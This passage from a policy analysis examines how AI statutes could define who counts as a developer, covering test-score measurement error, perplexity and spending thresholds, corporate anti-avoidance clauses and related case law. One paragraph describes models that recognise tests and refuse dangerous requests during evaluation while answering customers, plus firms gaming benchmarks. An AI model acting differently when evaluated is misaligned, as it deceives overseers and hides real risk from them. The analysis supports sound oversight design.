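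Suppose a rule treats a modifier as a developer if the modified model scores at least ten percentage points higher than the original on a 400-question test. If each model is given a different set of 400 questions and answers about half correctly, the random error in the difference is about 7 points either way at the usual 95% level. A measured gain of 8 points could therefore be a true gain of anything from 1 to 15. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces the error, since their answers tend to be similar.

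Another problem with L1 is that it ignores the direction of each change, so random errors in different abilities add up instead of cancelling out. If each of four scores typically differs by 0.1 between two tests of the same model, the L1 distance between the two results will be about 0.4, and a legal threshold would have to be well above that.

A company can budget its compute before training, but it can't measure a change in behaviour until it has made the change. By then it has spent the money and may have promised the product to customers. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and doubt that one will appear soon. The company can still test the model before release, although a behavioural test can't show what the model will do in a harness that someone else builds later.

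**Small firms.** Williams and colleagues warn that some start-ups may leave the market and others may ignore the law if they think enforcement is unlikely. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms scan for risks, follow a code of conduct and fill in documentation templates instead of completing the full process, but the firms would remain just as liable for any harm.

### Gaming the measure

Companies usually want high scores on tests of ability, but when a high score brings legal duties, some have a reason to score lower or to make a modified model look like the original. A firm could train its model to repeat the original's answers to well-known benchmark questions, which would keep its CAPA score high even if the model behaved very differently elsewhere. Secret questions would prevent this, but then the firm could not run the test itself to check whether it had become a provider.

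A score can also be misleading unintentionally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A modified model that recognizes a test might refuse dangerous requests during it but answer them for customers. Comparing its score with the original model's would then understate the change, and the modifier might not realize this.

Two leading AI companies recently disagreed about perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and seems harder to manipulate. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity to inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A legislature could also use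 perplexity to define who develops a frontier model.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the prediction error, or loss, used in scaling laws. If a model always gives the actual next piece of text a 50% probability, its perplexity is 2 and its loss is about 0.69. OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. The models' loss on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 by the time they began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

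Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss would still work if developers learned to train equally good models with less computation. A researcher at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, considers loss a much better measure than compute for this reason (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

The drawback is that developers measure loss after pre-training, before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to solve problems. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In his reply of 4 December, Anthropic's Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists them: loss does not register reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number through the way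 they set up training or format the test, and a limit could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. It also reproduces some of Kaplan's figures, including scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

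A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would apply to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Loss would work even less well for defining modifiers, because a company that uses only reinforcement learning on someone else's model doesn't change the base model's loss, however much the finished product improves.

A developer could game a limit on loss without changing its final model much. For example, it might move some code from pre-training to a later stage, so that the model predicts code less well when the developer measures it. Each company also tests on its own private code, so Kaplan says outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers. A law would need a common test, held by someone other than the companies. Mowshowitz adds that models that divide text into pieces differently can get different scores.

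Developers might also make progress that the limit doesn't measure. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve at 52% of the rate of the leading ones (95% range: 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

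Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A company would find it harder to manipulate all of them at once, but testing would cost more. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and thought regulatory scrutiny might deter such manipulation.

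### What presumptions and safe harbours can save

A legislature can reduce the cost of a behavioural test by not applying it to everyone. It could presume that a modifier is not a developer if it used little compute and left the safeguards alone, while allowing the regulator to prove otherwise. Suppose there are 1,000 modifiers and a full evaluation costs $20,000. If all of them needed an evaluation, they would spend $20 million. If the presumption cleared 950 of them, the other 50 would spend $1 million. But the law would not cover any dangerous models made by the 950 until the regulator found them.

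A presumption settles who benefits from uncertainty in a measurement, though it doesn't make the measurement more accurate. A company with a measured gain of 8 points and a possible error of 7 would escape a 10-point threshold if the regulator had to prove that the gain exceeded it, but would probably be covered if the company had to prove that the gain was below it. The company would need access to the original model to make its case, which is one reason to put the burden of proof on whoever holds that model.

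A safe harbour gives more certainty, because companies that meet its conditions know they are not covered. The original developer could test its model after various kinds of fine-tuning and publish limits within which its safety evidence still holds. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers allow "buffers" for likely changes. The original developer, which has the best access to the model, would then do most of the testing once, and small firms could check their plans against the published limits before training.

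Such limits would be only as reliable as the predictions behind them, and Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet make those predictions well. Original developers might also set very narrow limits to protect themselves from liability or competitors. A wide safe harbour would let companies design their work to fall just within its precise boundaries. A legislature could reduce this danger by withholding protection from deliberate schemes, as the SEC did in Rule 144.

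## Rules based on the company, and general anti-avoidance clauses

Compute totals, edited weights and test scores all describe a model, and a company can sometimes change the model to get a different legal result. A legislature could instead place duties on any company that spends enough on AI research, whichever models it builds. It could also keep a technical definition of a developer and add a general clause that lets a court or regulator disregard arrangements meant to avoid that definition.

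### Regulating companies by what they spend

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that laws on the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample statute uses an illustrative threshold of $1 billion. It covers anyone who spent more than that on research and development aimed at broadly capable models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They think five to ten American firms build systems of this kind.

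They argue that training compute is becoming harder to define and less informative. States would have to decide whether to count the work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier checkpoint, and how to treat a new model trained below the threshold with a design that the company discovered using a model above it. If states decided differently, a model could fall under the law in one state but not in another. A yearly spending total includes failed runs without anyone having to assign them to a particular model.

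Some risks also don't come from any single model. A foreign government might steal a company's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in internal procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. American law therefore regulates many financial firms as institutions, but approves drugs individually.

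A company-based law could also avoid having to define a "new model", which has been difficult in the EU. The company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or selling. Between reports, it would disclose major decisions that might greatly increase capability or risk. Because whether the law applied would depend on the company's spending, it could not escape the law by choosing not to look for dangerous capabilities.

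### Three firms under a $1 billion trigger

The hypothetical firms below show how a spending trigger differs from California's SB 53, which combines training compute with revenue.

| Firm | Largest training run | Yearly spending and revenue | Sample $1 billion trigger | Large frontier developer under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with a strong model | 2 × 10^25 operations | Spends $40 million, earns $10 million | Not covered | No |
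| Group with four subsidiaries | 2 × 10^26, in one subsidiary | Each spends $300 million; the group earns $2 billion | Not covered on a literal reading | Yes, because affiliates' revenue counts |
| Laboratory without a product | 2 × 10^26 operations | Spends $2 billion, earns $5 million | Covered | No, only an ordinary frontier developer |

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach could miss small firms. If dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, they would still want company-based rules for the leading developers, but they say they don't have a very good answer for everyone else. They suggest better protection for critical infrastructure, and worry that restricting possession of powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

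If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, Cursor's own training for Composer 2 would have cost about $18 million in compute, less than 2% of the sample threshold. Removing a model's refusals can cost far less. A spending trigger therefore can't replace rules for companies that modify models.

The group with four subsidiaries spends $1.2 billion in total, but no subsidiary spends more than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to deal with such schemes using existing doctrines, such as "piercing the veil", which makes a company's owners answer for its debts, or the common control tests of banking law. They also think evasion would be obvious among so few firms. But American corporate law generally treats each company in a group as separate, and *Corporate Family Matters* (Chatman, 2021) criticizes it for not developing a statutory scheme for these relationships. A court would have to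 choose a doctrine from another field, and might choose a narrow one.

Legislators can avoid this problem by adding up the spending of affiliates. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act, already adds up affiliates' revenue. It defines a person's affiliate as anyone who controls them, is controlled by them or shares a controlling owner with them, even through intermediaries. A laboratory that three firms own equally may have no controlling owner, so a spending rule would also need to cover people who act together.

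A laboratory without a product may be building one of the world's most capable models, yet fall below a revenue threshold just as a small business does. Counting spending can bring it within the rules for large developers. In New York, the choice of test also affects enforcement, because the main civil penalties in S. 8828 apply only to large frontier developers. The laboratory would have to publish a transparency report, but the state could not use those penalties if it failed to.

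Whether a company exceeds a spending threshold can depend on how spending is measured. A company might buy $3 billion of chips and spread the cost over five years in its accounts. If "spent" means cash paid, the company exceeds the $1 billion threshold in the first year. If it means the yearly accounting cost, the chips add only $600 million a year, and the company may never exceed the threshold. The sample statute does not specify which measure applies. It also counts only research aimed, expressly or foreseeably, at abilities comparable to typical human cognition, so a company that builds a specialized coding model could argue that its research has a narrower aim.

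### Mixed triggers and a 2026 proposal

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York already combine a model trigger with a company trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a different combination a sensible intermediate step. The law would apply to a company once it had trained one model above 10^26 operations, and the company's duties would then extend to all its risky activities. This would work well for a developer like Anthropic, because training one very large model would be enough to bring its smaller but highly capable releases under the law.

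A rule based on the company could also count the computation used to run models. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the threshold regimes it compares imposes duties based on this computation. A law that counted everything a company spent on compute would include it, but would also cover companies that only run other people's models for customers.

In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) published a blueprint for a federal law that would cover only "a handful of well-resourced frontier developers". The government would set minimum safety standards, check that developers met them and receive regular confidential information about the automation of AI research. Developers that complied would also satisfy any state requirements that were no stricter, but states could set stricter ones. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed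 it. Company-based rules suit automated research because it happens inside the developer, often before there is a new model to release.

### Clauses on corporate structure

The final text of California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required courts to disregard corporate formalities and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if two conditions were met. The companies had to have designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability", and the structure had to have hindered penalties, damages or a court order.

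A developer could put its model into a subsidiary with $10,000 in the bank and keep its money in the parent company. If the subsidiary broke the law, the clause could make the parent pay. But the clause did not determine who was a developer. If two subsidiaries each used 6 × 10^25 operations and neither counted as a developer, neither would have broken the law, and the parent would have no liability to share.

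The bill also cancelled contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to its products. Companies already try to reassign legal roles in other fields. Yew and colleagues describe how Microsoft argued that, under EU data protection law, schools were responsible for telling students how their data was used.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as introduced that March, copied both provisions almost word for word. The amended version that the Senate and Assembly passed in June dropped them. It kept a rule that made anyone who acquired full intellectual property rights in a frontier model its large developer, if the seller kept none of those rights. Without the clause on corporate structure, a developer might have used that rule to move its duties to a new company with few assets.

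The 2026 bill has neither the clause nor the transfer rule, but it requires large frontier developers to disclose their owners. A private company must name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, while a listed company must name only those with at least 50%. The developer must renew this disclosure every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes. These records would help a regulator prove common control, but they don't give it the power to disregard a company's structure.

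### Abuse of rights in EU law

Recital 22 of the EU's AI Act, on circumvention by companies outside the EU, helps courts interpret the Act but creates no duties itself. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, goes further by forbidding companies to divide their services to stay below its thresholds. If a company does so, Article 13 lets the European Commission designate it as subject to the Act anyway.

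EU courts can also use a general principle against abuse of rights. Its best-known statement is in *Halifax*, a 2006 judgment of the Court of Justice about value added tax (VAT). Halifax, a British bank, could recover only a small part of the VAT on building new call centres, because most banking services are exempt from the tax. It arranged the building work through subsidiaries so that the group could recover all of it. The Court held that such an arrangement is abusive if two things are true:

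1. Although it meets the formal conditions, it produces a tax advantage that would defeat the purpose of the rules.
2. Objective evidence shows that its essential aim is to obtain that advantage.

If so, the tax authority can treat the transactions as if the abusive steps had not happened, but the Court required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty. The Court had already applied a similar test outside tax law in *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), to a German company that collected farm subsidies for exporting starch products to Switzerland, then sent the products straight back.

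It is unsettled whether the principle applies to the AI Act. The argument for applying it is that it is a general principle of EU law, and companies can defeat a safety rule as easily as a tax rule. But Halifax and the starch exporter claimed money from the state, whereas a company that stays below a compute threshold only argues that a duty does not apply to it. Even if the Court extended the principle, the Commission might be able to impose a provider's duties from then on but not fine the company for its earlier conduct. The Commission may not need the principle for modified models, since it can already find a "significant change" below the one-third figure.

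### What a full clause would contain

A legislature that wanted a general clause for AI developers could take the following approach:

| Part | What the clause would provide |
|---|---|
| Effect | The steps, taken together, produce a model that would have made someone a developer if one person had done the same work directly |
| Purpose | Objective evidence shows that avoiding developer status was a main reason for the steps, and the result conflicts with the purpose stated in the statute |
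| Burden of proof | The regulator must prove the effect and produce evidence of the purpose; the company can then show that it would have made the same choices without the law |
| Advance ruling | A company can disclose its plan and receive a binding answer within 60 days, valid while the facts remain the same |
| Penalty | The regulator first identifies the developer and sets a deadline for carrying out its duties; it can impose a fine only if someone concealed the steps, ignored a ruling or missed the deadline |

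Like Britain's general anti-abuse rule, this clause depends partly on purpose. The company has to explain its choices because it holds the budgets, emails and engineering plans. The clause is milder on penalties than section 7701(o) of the American tax code, where good faith is no defence.

A system of advance rulings needs a rule for cases where the regulator doesn't answer in time. One solution is to let the company proceed without risking a fine, while allowing the regulator to impose duties later. The regulator could publish its rulings without naming the companies, so that others wouldn't have to ask the same question.

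### A planned sale and an ordinary one

Suppose a company called Alder plans to train a general-purpose model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. Alder does the first 9 × 10^25 operations, then sells the weights to Birch, a new company run by Alder's former finance director. Birch does the remaining 6 × 10^25 and licenses the model back to Alder. Alder owns no shares in Birch, so the two may not count as affiliates.

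Cedar and Dogwood, also invented companies, do much the same. Cedar trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and sells the weights to Dogwood, which trains it further with 6 × 10^25 more and grants Cedar a licence. An outsider who saw only the compute records and the list of transactions could not tell the two sales apart.

| Evidence | Alder and Birch | Cedar and Dogwood |
|---|---|---|
| When the seller decided to sell | Before training began | After it ran out of money |
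| Price of the weights | $1 | $30 million, after competing bids |
| Who directed the later training | Alder's engineers, on loan | Dogwood's own engineers |
| Who can use the finished model | Only Alder | Any paying customer, including Cedar |

If SB 53 counts only the computation that each company performs, none of the four is a frontier developer. The clause would let the regulator combine Alder's and Birch's steps, because together those steps produced the model Alder had planned from the start. The $1 price and the borrowed engineers suggest that Birch had no independent role. The regulator would treat Alder as having trained the whole model unless the company could give another convincing reason for the sale. If SB 53 instead counts the original training towards the buyer's total, Birch is already a frontier developer, but the clause could still help by placing the duties on Alder, which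 has the money and the engineers.

The clause would not apply to Cedar and Dogwood, which had ordinary commercial reasons for the sale. Their model could still be identical to Alder's, and so just as dangerous. If the legislature wants someone to test the model, it has to change the definition, for example by counting earlier training whenever a company adds a substantial amount of its own.

Even innocent companies would face some burdens. Dogwood's lawyers might advise it to seek a ruling, and Cedar might go bankrupt during the 60 days. If Alder were careful, it could also pay a market price and write memos about business strategy. The regulator would then have to rely on facts that are harder to disguise, such as the exclusive licence and the timing of the plan.

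### Fair notice and literal readings

The US Constitution requires laws to give people fair notice of what they must do. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's orders against television networks over brief swearing and nudity, because the networks had aired the material before the FCC announced that it would treat such moments as indecent. A company could make a similar argument if a regulator reclassified it as a developer and fined it for its conduct in the previous year.

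The Supreme Court usually tolerates more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, and said in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that a requirement of intent can reduce a law's vagueness. Advance rulings and a grace period before any fine would also help, but some uncertainty would remain because a company may not realize that its plan is unusual enough to need a ruling.

Outside tax, judges have no established economic substance doctrine, and some think that closing loopholes is the legislature's job. Judges disagreed about this in *ABC v. Aereo* (2014). Copyright law gives owners control over "public" performances. Aereo streamed broadcast television over the internet, but assigned each viewer their own tiny antenna and made a separate copy of the programme for each, so that every transmission went to only one person. An appeals court accepted that these transmissions were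 not public performances. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, because Aereo closely resembled the cable companies that Congress had meant to cover. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that it was not the Court's job to plug loopholes.

A company can't safely predict which approach a court will take to an AI statute. A written anti-avoidance clause would help, because even a judge who reads statutes literally has to apply it. But the clause should list the definitions it covers, to avoid a dispute like the one over when section 7701(o) is relevant.

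### What belongs in the statute

Federal courts in the US now defer less to an agency that tries to close a gap by redefining "developer". Under *Chevron* deference, they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide on the best reading themselves and follow the agency only if its reasoning persuades them or Congress gave it the power to define the term.

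The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute about electric motors. Congress let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these as motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the definition. The department would have more difficulty today, because Congress never expressly told it to define the term. An agency that interpreted "developer" to include Alder could face the same challenge the SEC did over its dealer rule.

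The institute explains that a statute can set a broad definition and expressly let an agency write and update a more technical one. The broad definition is harder to challenge in court, and the agency can use its expertise on the details. President Biden's 2023 executive order was similar. It described dangerous capabilities in general terms, set temporary thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, and directed the Commerce Department to replace the thresholds with its own technical conditions.

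The permission must be wide enough for the agency to change what it measures. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second, and the government had to revise the threshold repeatedly as ordinary computers improved. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and the controls did little for several years. An AI agency that could revise only a compute threshold could have the same problem.

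Very broad permission brings other legal risks. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political significance. A company might invoke it against an agency that replaced a compute threshold with a capabilities test ten years after the statute passed. Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is usually easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court left it that way in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

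Updating a regulation is also often slow. The institute estimates that public notice and comment normally takes several months to several years, and that White House review adds several months for major rules. Congress can shorten the process by setting deadlines or waiving some steps.

The statute should therefore state the purpose of the definitions, the conditions for disregarding an arrangement, the burden of proof and the maximum fine for the clause applied to Alder. The agency could set the compute figures, counting rules and procedure for advance rulings, and publish worked examples. New York's 2026 bill lets a state office make rules "to implement" the act, but does not expressly let it redefine "frontier developer". *Loper Bright* does not bind New York's courts when they interpret state law, but a sentence expressly stating the office's powers would still make a dispute about them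 less likely.
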